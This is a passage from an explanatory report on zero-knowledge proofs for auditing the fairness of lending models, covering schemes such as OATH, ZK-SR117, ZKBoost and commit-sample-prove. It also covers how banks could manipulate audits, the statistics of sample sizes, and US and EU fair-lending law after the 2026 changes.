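| LeNet-5, 62,000 parameters | 5.9 s | 12 hours | OATH's estimate from Mystique |
| ResNet-50, 23.5 million parameters | 333 s | 29 days | OATH's estimate from Mystique |
| ResNet-101, 42.5 million parameters | 535 s | 47 days | OATH's estimate from Mystique |
| GPT-2, 64-token input | 148 s | 13 days | 2026 measurement, 192-core machine |
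| Language model, 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes | 79 days | zkLLM, GPUs |

Sanjaya and colleagues measured the GPT-2 figure for an existing system. The figure for 13 billion parameters comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2025 described zkLLM as the most recent scheme. The hardware differs too much for a fair ranking. Still, the largest language model in the table has about 300 times as many parameters as ResNet-101 and takes less than twice as long, so newer methods and GPUs help.

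The sampled decisions don't depend on each other, so a bank could prove them in parallel. With a hundred machines like the one that ran zkLLM, the proofs would take about 19 hours instead of 79 days. That would be expensive, though perhaps not for a company that already runs such a model for millions of customers.

Most lenders use much smaller models. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) took 42 seconds to generate a fairness proof for 10,000 records and a model of 100 small decision trees, and 2 seconds to verify it. At that rate of 4.2 milliseconds per record, proving a million decisions would take 70 minutes. For models like this, a bank could probably prove every decision instead of a sample, and the hashes would be the main obstacle.

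The extra checks could also support individual fairness, a stricter standard under which similar applicants must receive the same decision. Rathi and colleagues extend OATH to this standard by comparing pairs of real applicants, but a million applicants form about 500 billion pairs, so this quickly becomes impractical. Their alternative is to run the model once more on each application with only the sensitive attribute changed. This makes the comparison between groups that FairProof's published method lacks. A model with separate cutoffs for each group would fail this test if any applicant's score fell between them.

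### What has to come from outside

OATH relies on applicants to send their hashes to the auditor. If an applicant doesn't, the auditor doesn't know she exists, and the bank can use any model for her. This is harmless if people forget at random. But if only users of a special app send hashes, the bank can use the committed model for them and another for everyone else. The bank could have its own website send the hashes, but then it would be reporting on its own conduct. An auditor could at least compare the number of hashes with the number of applications in the bank's accounts.

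The applicants also have to be real. Suppose the bank has 10,000 applicants in each group and approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If it then invents 2,000 members of group B with excellent finances, whom its model approves, group B's rate rises to 6,000 / 12,000, or 50%, and the gap halves. Every check succeeds, because the model does approve the invented applicants and their hashes match. *OATH* assumes that someone has authenticated all the clients beforehand.

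A bank that follows the protocol can still get a misleading result if its data on sensitive attributes are inaccurate. If two groups are the same size and 10% of each is mislabeled, regardless of the decisions they received, the measured gap is 80% of the true one. A gap of 0.18 would appear as 0.144 and pass a threshold of 0.15. The proofs can't detect this, since the labels match what the applicants submitted. Separate cutoffs for each group make the problem worse, because they give applicants a reason to claim membership of the group with the lower cutoff.

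When groups are small, an audit can measure the gap exactly among the applicants it covers and still be weak evidence about the model. If a model's long-run approval rates are 56% and 44%, an audit of 200 applicants per group will find a gap above 0.15 about 27% of the time by chance, even if it checks every decision. With 3,800 applicants per group, this happens less than 1% of the time. A small lender might need to collect decisions for years before passing or failing an audit was good evidence of whether its model is fair.

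Luck and colleagues, two of whom also worked on OATH, rate it as resistant to providers that forge data to pass an audit, but note that it depends on continuous verification during deployment. If the auditor stops after the first year, the bank can then switch models, and applicants will have no way of noticing.

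## A fair-lending design on United States mortgage data, and what the law asks for

Researchers chose the definitions and thresholds in the previous sections, but a bank supervisor has to work with the law. In *ZK-SR117* (2026), Uddin, Orpita and colleagues designed a proof of the demographic parity gap for examiners of US banks and tested it on real mortgage applications. The name comes from SR 11-7, a 2011 letter in which the Federal Reserve set out how banks should manage the risk that their models are wrong.

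The applications come from 2022 public records collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which requires lenders to report mortgage applications, their outcomes and the applicants' race. Uddin and colleagues kept 409,905 applications for ordinary home-purchase loans and held back a quarter for testing.

### Counting approvals in chunks

The bank runs its model on a sample of records inside the proof and counts the approvals in each group. Adding up thousands of results is the hard part. When a single circuit did all the adding, the totals exceeded the range the software had prepared for. On real records, the results were off by 28.7%, 4.4% and 97.9% for batches of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 respectively. Adding the results in pairs avoided this problem, but then the software couldn't finish preparing the circuit within the 90 to 280 seconds allowed, even for batches of 1,024 to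 2,048.

The design that worked splits the sample into chunks of 1,024 records, with a separate proof for each. Each proof reveals the chunk's counts for each group. Anyone can add up the counts from all the chunks and calculate the gap, so this step needs no proof.

The main test used 32 chunks, or 32,768 records, of which 6,166 came from nonwhite applicants. Each proof took at most 4 seconds to generate, and verifying all 32 took less than 2 seconds. The proofs gave a gap of 0.0624, compared with 0.0653 for all 102,477 held-back records. Most of the 0.0029 difference probably comes from sampling. When Uddin and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of this size, 95% of the gaps fell between 0.0545 and 0.0769, so a typical error is about 0.006, larger than the error in this sample.

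A string called a nonce determines which records enter the sample. In a real examination, as in OATH's audits, the examiner would make the random choice only after the bank had committed to its data. The design fixes each group's share of the sample in advance, because an early test that drew 64 records without fixed shares included only 12 nonwhite applicants and gave a gap far from the true one.

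### Which model the proofs cover

Uddin and colleagues trained their own logistic regression on the public records instead of testing a model supplied by a bank. It has about five parameters and predicts whether lenders approved an application from income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The gap of 0.0624 therefore describes a small model of many lenders' past decisions, not any particular lender.

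The paper clearly separates the working parts from the proposed ones:

| Part | In the experiment | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | built into the circuit | separate hiding commitment |
| Pool of records | local copy of public data | commitment made alongside the bank's regulatory filings |
| Nonce | fixed string chosen by the researchers | public randomness, signed by the examiner, on a schedule set in advance |
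| Choice of records | outside the proof | checked inside the proof |
| Supervisory requirements | parity gap, calibration, a data-cleaning rule | six others, including robustness and drift |

The missing commitment is the most serious of these gaps. Because the software builds the weights into the circuit, each model has its own verification key, the file an examiner uses to check its proofs. When Uddin and colleagues checked one model's proof against the key of a retrained model, the software rejected it. An examiner with one key can therefore tell that all 32 proofs concern the same circuit. But she can't tell what that circuit computes, because she would need the secret weights to generate the key herself. In principle, a dishonest bank could write a circuit that reports flattering counts and give her its key.

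If the weights were part of the witness instead, all banks with the same type of model could share one public circuit, and the examiner could generate the key without knowing any bank's weights. The proof could also refer to the same commitment as the proofs of inference that applicants receive.

Uddin and colleagues calculate that each audit leaks at most one bit about the model, namely whether it passed. This would be true of the proposed protocol, but in their experiment they published the gap itself and the counts for every chunk.

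The software also rejected a gradient-boosted decision tree model, which Uddin and colleagues call the workhorse of credit scoring. ExpProof used the same library, ezkl, for random forests, so the obstacle is probably the model's format rather than the trees themselves.

### American rules after the changes of 2026

*ZK-SR117* is named after SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve replaced with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April 2026, about four months before the paper appeared. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own version and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring the same day. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to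 banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers validating models and comparing their predictions with outcomes, so a bank could include a proof in its evidence, but an examiner couldn't use the guidance to demand one.

United States law on lending discrimination distinguishes between disparate treatment, where a lender treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a neutral policy disadvantages one group without a legitimate justification. A parity gap is mainly evidence of disparate impact. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed disparate-impact claims from 1977 until April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed them. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion violates the Act only if the lender intentionally designed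 or applied it as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

This rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and faces at least two lawsuits. In the first, the plaintiffs argue that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex already covers discriminatory effects (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

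Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court allowed these claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and both that Act and state laws remain unchanged (KPMG, 2026). Mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, saying it pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). A proven parity gap could therefore still matter for a home loan. For a credit card, its relevance depends mostly on state law, unless the lawsuits succeed.

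Even for a home loan, the gap is only the start of a case, because the lender can try to justify it. The proof doesn't show whether differences in credit history, which the test model doesn't use, would account for the gap. The size of the gap isn't decisive either. With the two thresholds Uddin and colleagues chose, a gap of 0.0624 fails at 0.05 and passes at 0.10. The effect of a 0.06 gap also depends on the approval rates. If a bank approves 94% of one group and 88% of the other, the second group is refused twice as often. With approval rates of 53% and 47%, it is refused only 13% more often.

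Anyone can also estimate the gap in a mortgage lender's actual decisions from the public HMDA records, without a proof. A proof about the model would be more useful before the lender starts using it, or for a type of loan without public records.

Individual fairness is closer to the ban on disparate treatment. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, a credit scoring system may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable. OATH's separate cutoffs for racial groups, or for men and women, appear to break this rule, so a US lender probably couldn't use them to reduce its gap. A bank could prove that changing only an applicant's race never changes its decision. But the proof wouldn't rule out an intentional proxy, because no one can tell from the weights why the bank chose a feature.

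US lenders must also give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, or tell them that they can ask for these. The 2026 rule didn't amend that section. ExpProof can prove that an explanation came from the model that made the decision, but LIME's coefficients are not quite reasons. Two applicants to the earlier loan model (0.5 × income − 0.25 × debt, with approval from 2) show the difference:

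| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | LIME coefficients (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2.2 | 1.95 | 1.61, −0.81 |
| Second | 10 | 12.2 | 1.95 | 1.61, −0.81 |

LIME ranks income first for both applicants. The second has twice the income of the first but more than five times the debt, so her letter should mention debt first. To produce such a reason, the bank has to compare her with a reference applicant, as SHAP does, and it has to choose that reference.

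### A European case about a €10 phone contract

EU law gives applicants a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union applied that right to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received about her profile suggested that her credit was good. Like the applicant whose bank might explain a different model, she couldn't tell whether the explanation described the assessment used to refuse her.

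The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and understandable to her, so neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which a bank could prove with two proofs of inference.

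A proof alone wouldn't satisfy this duty, since it isn't an explanation she can understand. But it could show that the explanation she receives describes what the company "actually applied". To allow that check, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. A proof could let her check her own score without seeing anyone else's.

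Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

### Showing the model to an authority

The Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It also ruled that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy.

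For most purposes, giving an authority the model seems better than giving it a proof. With the mortgage model's five parameters, the authority could calculate the gap for all 102,477 held-out records almost instantly. It could then try other definitions of fairness, inspect the training data and ask the bank why it chose each feature, whereas a proof establishes only the claim written into its circuit. Uddin and colleagues concede that their proofs replace only the numerical check in an examination that takes weeks or months, and that most of the rest is human judgement.

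Disclosure has the drawbacks of any third-party audit, and anyone with access might leak the model. The bank might also submit a different model from the one it uses.

A commitment would solve the last problem with very little computation. The bank could publish com before taking applications and give the authority the weights W and the random number r. The authority would recompute com to confirm that it had the right model, then examine the model however it liked. The bank could later use proofs of inference to show applicants that the same model had made their decisions. It would then never have to prove a fairness measure in zero knowledge.

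The bank could also run the tests in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that certifies which program it ran. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves are faster and simpler to use than their proofs. With an enclave, however, the examiner has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection of some enclaves.

### What an examiner has to check

A valid proof can still be about the wrong quantity. Uddin and colleagues also proved a measure of calibration, which should be zero if, for example, lenders approve 80% of the people the model gives an 80% chance of approval. The printed formula groups people into bins by predicted probability and compares the number of correct predictions in each bin with the sum of the probabilities. This is a standard method if "probability" means the model's confidence in its prediction. If it means the chance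 of approval, a perfectly calibrated model can get a score other than zero. Suppose the model gives 100 people a 10% chance each, and lenders approve ten of them. The model predicts a refusal for everyone and is correct 90 times, so the formula gives (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8.

The paper's wording allows either reading, and the proven error of 0.334 is surprisingly large for a logistic regression. The error could also have another cause, such as a training setting that gives refusals extra weight. All 32 proofs would verify in any case, so an examiner would have to read the circuit to find out.

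As with FairProof, the examiner also needs to know that nobody kept the secret numbers used to generate the public parameters. Uddin and colleagues used parameters from a public ceremony in which many people each contributed a secret. A forger would need all the secrets, so the parameters are safe if at least one participant deleted theirs.

Errors in the proof software are harder to rule out. Developers have had to fix published systems that, because of a missing check, would have accepted proofs of false statements. Ordinary tests rarely reveal such an error, because honest proofs still verify. The examiner should insist on an independent review of the exact version in use, and on tests in which someone deliberately tries to prove false statements.

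To check the rounding, someone has to run the original model on the same records and compare the results. For the calibration measure, Uddin and colleagues got 0.33397 without the proof and 0.33360 with it, which is close enough. Their figures for the parity gap are puzzling because they report errors of 11% to 18% for the single-sum circuit at 1,024 records but none for the chunks, which use the same kind of circuit on the same number of records. The chunks may avoid the error because they output counts instead of the finished gap. An examiner who can't see the weights could try the software on a public model of the same size.

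Data cleaning can affect the result far more than rounding. One chunk never finished because it contained a loan-to-value ratio about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably a placeholder code. Uddin and colleagues then limited every feature to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the training data, which reduced the gap for the held-back records from 0.0911 to 0.0653.

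They attribute the fall to that one record, but it was held back from training, so it couldn't have influenced the model, and by itself it could have changed the gap by only about 0.00005. More likely, the new limits also removed extreme values from the training data, which changed the model. The cleaning rule moved the gap by 0.026, about nine times the 0.0029 difference between the proven gap and the held-back gap. With a threshold of 0.08, it would have turned a failure into a pass. The examiner should therefore approve such a rule before the bank can see how it affects the gap.

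Finally, someone has to confirm that the records are real. If the bank can remove awkward applications before it commits to the pool, a random nonce gives a fair sample only of what is left. Uddin and colleagues propose that banks commit to the whole pool when they submit their HMDA reports, so that they can't change it later without being detected. This locks in what the bank reported, including each applicant's race, but doesn't make it accurate. An examiner would still have to compare some records with the original loan files, and perhaps contact a few applicants.

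## Proofs of fair training, proofs on a test set, and what they say about new applicants

The proofs described so far concern a finished model, which the provider can build however it likes. A provider can also prove something about how it trained the model. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) did this for decision trees in *Confidential-PROFITT*. They objected that an audit of a finished model can depend heavily on which records the auditor tests. They instead certify that the learning algorithm is fair, and conclude from this that the tree it produces is fair.

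### Trees that learn little about an applicant's group

A decision tree routes an applicant through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether her income is above 4, to a leaf that contains the decision. The training algorithm chooses these questions one at a time. At each node, it tries many candidates and picks the one whose answer is most informative about the outcome being predicted, such as repayment. The usual measure is information gain, the number of bits by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

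*Confidential-PROFITT* also computes the information gain about the sensitive attribute, and keeps it below a limit at every node. Suppose that 100 members of group A and 100 members of group B reach a node. Before the question, the uncertainty about a person's group is exactly 1 bit. Two possible questions compare as follows:

| Question | "Yes" in group A | "Yes" in group B | Gain about the group |
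|---|---|---|---|
| Is income above 4? | 60 | 40 | 0.03 bits |
| Does the applicant live in district 1? | 10 | 90 | 0.53 bits |

With a limit of 0.05 bits, the tree may split on income but not on the district, even if the district predicts repayment better. The rule therefore restricts proxies, which FairProof's certificates do not account for. The bank can adjust the degree of fairness by tightening or loosening the limit.

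Small gains can add up over the levels of a tree, however. If the groups are the same size, one question with a gain of 0.03 bits can't separate their approval rates by more than about 0.2, but ten levels of such questions can reveal up to 0.3 bits, which allows a gap of about 0.6. A limit on the gain at each node is therefore a weak guarantee for a deep tree. According to Luck and colleagues, the proof checks the fairness of the whole tree as well as the bounds at its intermediate nodes.

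The bank first commits to the tree and its training data. It then proves which path each training record takes through the tree, and that these paths respect the fairness bounds. The auditor sees neither the records nor the tree's questions. As described, the proof doesn't need to show that the algorithm chose the most informative question among those allowed. A hand-drawn tree would also pass if it met the bounds, which is fine if the aim is fairness and not accuracy.

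The bank needs only one such proof per model. In tests on the Adult, COMPAS, Default Credit, and Communities and Crime datasets, certifying a tree took less than 2 minutes for both demographic parity and equalized odds. Shamsabadi and colleagues also extended the method to ensembles of trees. A later system, *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees*, produces proofs that anyone can check without interacting with the provider.

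### Checking a training run without repeating it

Most lenders that use trees combine many of them. XGBoost, a popular library for this, builds small trees one after another, each of which corrects the errors of those before it, and adds up their scores. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, built the first proof of training for it. The public statement contains one commitment to the model and one to the training data. The provider proves that it knows a model M and a dataset D behind these commitments for which

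M = TrainXGB(D).

Repeating the whole training run inside a circuit would take far too much work. ZKBoost starts from the finished trees instead and checks them as follows:

1. Compute the starting score from the share of favourable outcomes in the data.
2. Send every record through every tree, and note which leaf it reaches and what its running score is.
3. For each tree, add up the remaining errors of the records at every node, working from the leaves to the root.
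4. Check that each leaf's value follows from these totals, and that no other question would have been better at any node.

The provider can prove many trees in parallel here because all the trees already exist, whereas ordinary training has to finish one tree before starting the next.

Checking a leaf is easy. Suppose four of eight past borrowers repaid, so the model starts by giving everyone a 50% chance of repaying. XGBoost computes two numbers for each record. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is −0.5 for those who repaid and 0.5 for the others. The Hessian is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for everyone. A leaf with three people who repaid and one who didn't has a total gradient of −1 and a total Hessian of 1. XGBoost divides the total gradient by the total Hessian plus a constant. If the constant is 1, the leaf's value is −1 / 2 = −0.5. The circuit can avoid the division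 by checking that −0.5 × 2 = −1.

Such checks are unsafe unless the circuit also limits the size of the numbers. For example, 2 × 51 = 102, which equals 1 modulo 101, so a dishonest provider could pass off 51 as half of 1. Melissaris and colleagues found similar gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference, and they added range checks throughout. They also replaced pruned branches with dummy nodes to hide the shape of the trees from the verifier.

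Standard XGBoost uses floating-point numbers, and its results can vary slightly between computers, so there is no single correct model to check against. ZKBoost therefore needs its own version of XGBoost, which uses scaled integers. Its accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's on three datasets, including one on credit defaults. A bank would have to train with this version from the start and would lose some features of standard XGBoost. On random forests, a simpler kind of ensemble, ZKBoost was 3 to 6 times as fast as Sparrow, the closest earlier system.

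ZKBoost has no fairness rule. If loan officers used to refuse members of group B who would have repaid, a model trained on their decisions will probably do the same, and the bank can still prove that it trained the model correctly. The proof might help in a dispute about intentional discrimination, because it shows that a public algorithm, not an employee, determined how the model uses someone's district. But the bank chose the training records. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining the proof of training with a proof about the data, for instance that it came from an approved source such as a census.

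### A true statement about the wrong people

A *Confidential-PROFITT* proof covers the people in the bank's training data, but applicants would like to know how the model will treat people who apply next month. The proof assumes that the bank commits to its training data honestly. The argument that a fair algorithm produces a fair tree holds for a dataset that the bank selected, so if the bank can choose the records freely, the proof provides little evidence about how the model treats anyone else.

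Luck and colleagues show that this problem is much more general. In most audits of a whole model, soundness covers only the audit dataset, while the auditor wants to know about the population the data came from. The auditor can therefore draw a wrong conclusion from a sound proof. In their experiments, a model certified at above 99% accuracy on the audit dataset could fall below 30% on fresh data from the same population, and a parity gap could diverge in a similar way.

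A bank can run into a milder form of the problem without meaning to cheat. Suppose it trains 20 models, each of which would approve 56% of group A and 44% of group B in the long run. It tests them on a public dataset with 200 people from each group and keeps the one that looks fairest. Each model's true gap is 0.12, but the measured gaps vary by about 0.05 because the sample is small. If these errors are independent, the smallest measured gap is typically about 0.03. The bank can then validly prove that its chosen model has a gap of 0.03 on this dataset.

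This problem would exist even without secrecy. If the bank published its weights, anyone could confirm that the gap on the public dataset was 0.03, but that figure would be just as misleading.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. *Confidential-PROFITT* is one of these. Three others prove a model's accuracy and are exposed if the auditor uses a public dataset, which their developers suggest is possible. FairProof was not exposed because its certificates need no audit dataset. OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, was not exposed because it checks fairness on clients' queries as well as on calibration data. The third unexposed scheme, by Kang and colleagues, proves the accuracy of neural networks. The provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test set, and both sides pay a deposit, which the provider loses if it can't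 prove the accuracy it claimed.

Even the schemes that passed this review prove claims only about particular records or queries. The auditor also needs a statistical argument to draw a conclusion about other people.

### Commit first, then draw the data

Luck and colleagues supply this argument for a protocol they call commit-sample-prove:

1. The provider commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
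2. The auditor draws n records at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on these records.

The order of these steps matters because the provider can no longer change the model by the time it sees the records. The records are therefore as new to the model as next month's applicants. The bank in the example could still train 20 models, but it would have to choose one before the auditor drew the sample. The proof in step 3 can come from an existing system. Luck and colleagues say the three accuracy schemes in their review would fit into the protocol easily.

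A random sample can't show exactly how a model behaves in the whole population. If the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, no feasible test can reliably separate a model with an error rate of 4.99% from one with 5.01%. The protocol therefore uses a tolerance δ. A model counts as good if its true error rate is at most t, and the auditor accepts a model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ. The protocol guarantees that an accepted model has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ.

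Luck and colleagues call this property relaxed knowledge soundness. Let F̃ be the weaker requirement that the true error rate is at most t + 2δ. The protocol is F̃-relaxed knowledge sound with error κ if any provider that passes the audit with probability p must know, with probability at least p − κ, a model that matches its commitment and satisfies F̃. The formal definition also allows for a provider that knows two different models matching the same commitment, but the binding property makes it infeasible to find such a pair.

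Most of κ comes from bad luck in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the probability that the measured error rate is off by δ or more to

2 exp(−2nδ²).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and the limit is 2 × 0.000335, or about 0.0007. If t is 5%, the auditor accepts any model with a measured error rate of up to 7%, and the possible results are:

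| True error rate of the committed model | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | passes with a probability of at least 99.93% |
| between 5% and 9% | may pass or fail |
| above 9% | fails with a probability of at least 99.93% |

Halving the tolerance requires four times as many records, so a δ of 0.01 takes 40,000 for the same level of certainty.

The formula is conservative because it has to cover every possible error rate, including those near 50%, where samples vary most. When errors are rare, an exact calculation gives a better result. With a δ of 0.01 and only 10,000 records, a model with a true error rate of 7% would pass, by having a measured rate of 6% or less, in fewer than one in 10,000 audits.

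A commitment of the usual kind could in principle match several models, so the formal proof has to rule out a provider choosing among them after seeing the audit data. Luck and colleagues consider a procedure that extracts the model from a successful provider, then rewinds the provider to the moment after the commitment and gives it new audit data. If the procedure extracts a different model this time, someone has broken the commitment. If it extracts the same model, that model has passed a test on records drawn after it was fixed, and by Hoeffding's inequality a bad model is very unlikely to pass.

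### The smaller group sets the sample size

The protocol works in the same way for the demographic parity gap, but the auditor now has to estimate two approval rates, and both can be off by δ. She therefore accepts a measured gap of up to t + 2δ, and the guarantee is that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. The probability of a wrong result is at most

4 exp(−2n_min δ²),

where n_min is the number of records from the smaller group.

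With 10,000 records from each group and a δ of 0.02, this is about 0.0013. But if the sample contains 10,000 people in total and only a tenth of them belong to group B, n_min is 1,000 and the formula gives 1.8. A limit above 1 on a probability is no limit at all. The next table shows how many records the formula requires to keep the probability at 0.001:

| δ | True gap may exceed t by | Records from the smaller group | Total if it makes up 10% of the sample |
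|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 10,400 | 104,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 41,500 | 415,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 166,000 | 1,660,000 |

These tolerances are large compared with the gaps that matter. With a δ of 0.02, a regulator has to set t at 0.02 and reject any measured gap above 0.06 to be sure the true gap is below 0.10. A bank with a true gap of 0.08 would then usually fail, even though it meets the regulator's standard.

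The auditor can use far fewer records. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each group separately, so she can draw equal numbers from both, as OATH's audits do, instead of letting group B make up a tenth of the sample. She can also apply the inequality directly to the difference between the two approval rates. To keep the chance that a bad model passes below 0.001 with a δ of 0.02, she then needs about 4,300 records from each group instead of 10,400.

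Producing the proofs is no longer the main obstacle, at least for tree models. At the speed Masserova and colleagues measured for AudiFair, proving the decisions on 20,800 records would take about a minute and a half. AudiFair uses commitments and a joint coin toss, much like ExpProof's jointly chosen random numbers, to prevent either side from manipulating the test data. The whole audit can take place before the bank serves its first customer, whereas OATH needs real applications.

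Another advantage of a parity audit is that the auditor doesn't need to know who would repay. To audit a lender's accuracy, she would have to wait for the outcomes of real loans, which can take years.

In both kinds of audit, the guarantee covers only the population from which the auditor drew her sample. Suppose a bank approves 55% of applicants from group A. Half of its group B applicants come from a region where it approves 60% of them, and half from a region where it approves 40%, so it approves 50% of group B overall and the gap between the groups is 0.05. The next year, the bank advertises heavily in the second region, which now supplies 80% of group B applicants. With the same model, the approval rate for group B falls to 44% and the gap rises to 0.11, which an audit of the first year's applicants would not have detected.

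### Why audit data works only once

The provider sees the records during the audit because it has to run its model on them. If the bank later trains a new version, that version can depend on the records, deliberately or not, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Luck and colleagues conclude that a secure audit is unlikely to be possible with a known public dataset, or with a test dataset that the auditor reuses after the provider has learned much of it. This rules out Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which researchers used to test most of the systems in the earlier sections. These datasets are fine for measuring proving times, but a bank's certificate shouldn't rely on them.

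Collecting new data for every audit is expensive. A lender that updates its model every month and needs 20,800 records per audit would use about 250,000 in a year. The auditor could use secure multiparty computation to hide the records from the lender, which would let her reuse them. The lender would still learn a little about the hidden records from each pass or fail, so she would eventually have to replace them. She could also audit real applications continuously, as OATH does, since customers supply new records. But the model would then be making decisions about people before anyone had established that it was fair.

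The protocol's guarantee applies to a single audit, so an auditor should also count how many models a bank submits. If a bad model has a 0.07% chance of passing, and the bank can submit a new one after each failure, the chance that at least one of 100 bad models passes is about 6.5%, even if each audit uses new data. A certificate should state how many earlier attempts failed, and the auditor could require a stricter test after each failure.

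### Training data has no independent source

Commit-sample-prove depends on the auditor being able to choose the test data. She can't choose the data for a proof of training, because the provider has to supply the data the model learns from. If she replaced a bank's loan records with her own random sample, the bank would have a different model.

*Confidential-PROFITT* is a partial exception, because it checks fairness by following records through a finished tree. Luck and colleagues think the auditor's records could replace the training records in this check. The parity gap of the whole tree would then generalize to new applicants as described above. The limits at individual nodes are harder, and they leave those for future work. One difficulty is sample size. A full tree has 1,024 nodes at its tenth level, so a sample of 10,000 records would leave about ten at each, far too few to estimate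 how much a question reveals about someone's group.

Other properties may have no good test on a finished model. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data, usually by adding random noise during training. *Confidential-DPproof*, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, presents a way to prove that a provider followed such a procedure. Its largest reported experiment, on the image dataset CIFAR-10, took about 100 hours and reached 91% accuracy. Measuring the finished model's privacy from outside also takes a lot of computation, and Luck and colleagues don't offer a version of their protocol for it. The certificate therefore still depends on assumptions about the training data that the auditor can't check.

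Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key. The provider would then prove, without revealing the records, that every record in the committed training data carries a valid signature from a different person. This would prevent a bank, for example, from altering what loan applicants submitted or counting the same person several times.

The bank could still influence the result in several ways. Someone independent would have to issue the keys, because a bank that issued them itself could invent customers. Applicants can sign their stated income, but the bank records whether they repaid, so it could falsify that part of the training data. It could also leave out genuine records it didn't like, and the signatures on the remaining records wouldn't reveal the omission. To prevent this, the bank would have to commit to a complete list of its customers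 and prove that the training data included all of them. Luck and colleagues say that making such a scheme efficient, and proving it secure against more general manipulation of the data, remain open problems.

If the only aim is to show that a finished model is fair to new applicants, a test on fresh data is the better choice, because it works however the bank trained the model. Proofs of training are more useful for claims about the training itself, for instance that the bank excluded data it had no right to use.

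### Fewer evaluations, but not fewer records

An audit needs human work as well as computation if people have to judge the results. Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of a bank's refusal letters an ordinary customer would understand. Judging 40,000 letters at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours. The bank could do this work, but the regulator would have no reason to trust the bank's count.

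In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study how an auditor with few resources can check such a claim with help from a provider she doesn't trust. In the simplest version, the auditor draws the sample and the provider reports a verdict on every item. The auditor compares the average with the provider's claim, then judges a few random items herself. If the bank has understated the number of incomprehensible letters by 400, at least 1% of its verdicts are false. The probability that 700 random checks miss them all is at most 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.0009. The regulator therefore needs about 117 hours instead of 6,700.

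In general, let g be the gap between the error the auditor tolerates in the claim and the error she must detect. She needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g² if she works alone. The provider's help reduces this to a number proportional to 1/g, though the provider still does about 1/g² evaluations. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither figure can be substantially improved. Several auditors could check the same claim this way, each with relatively few evaluations. The method also applies to accuracy, calibration and group fairness, because each reduces to a few averages of yes/no results.

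These protocols are not zero-knowledge, and they assume that the auditor can query the model. For a secret model, the auditor could ask for a proof of inference for each random check. A bank would then prove 700 decisions instead of 40,000, a saving similar to the one OATH gets from sampling. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the provider leaves the model unchanged and that the auditor collects the data after training. Both would be ensured if the provider committed to the model before the sampling.

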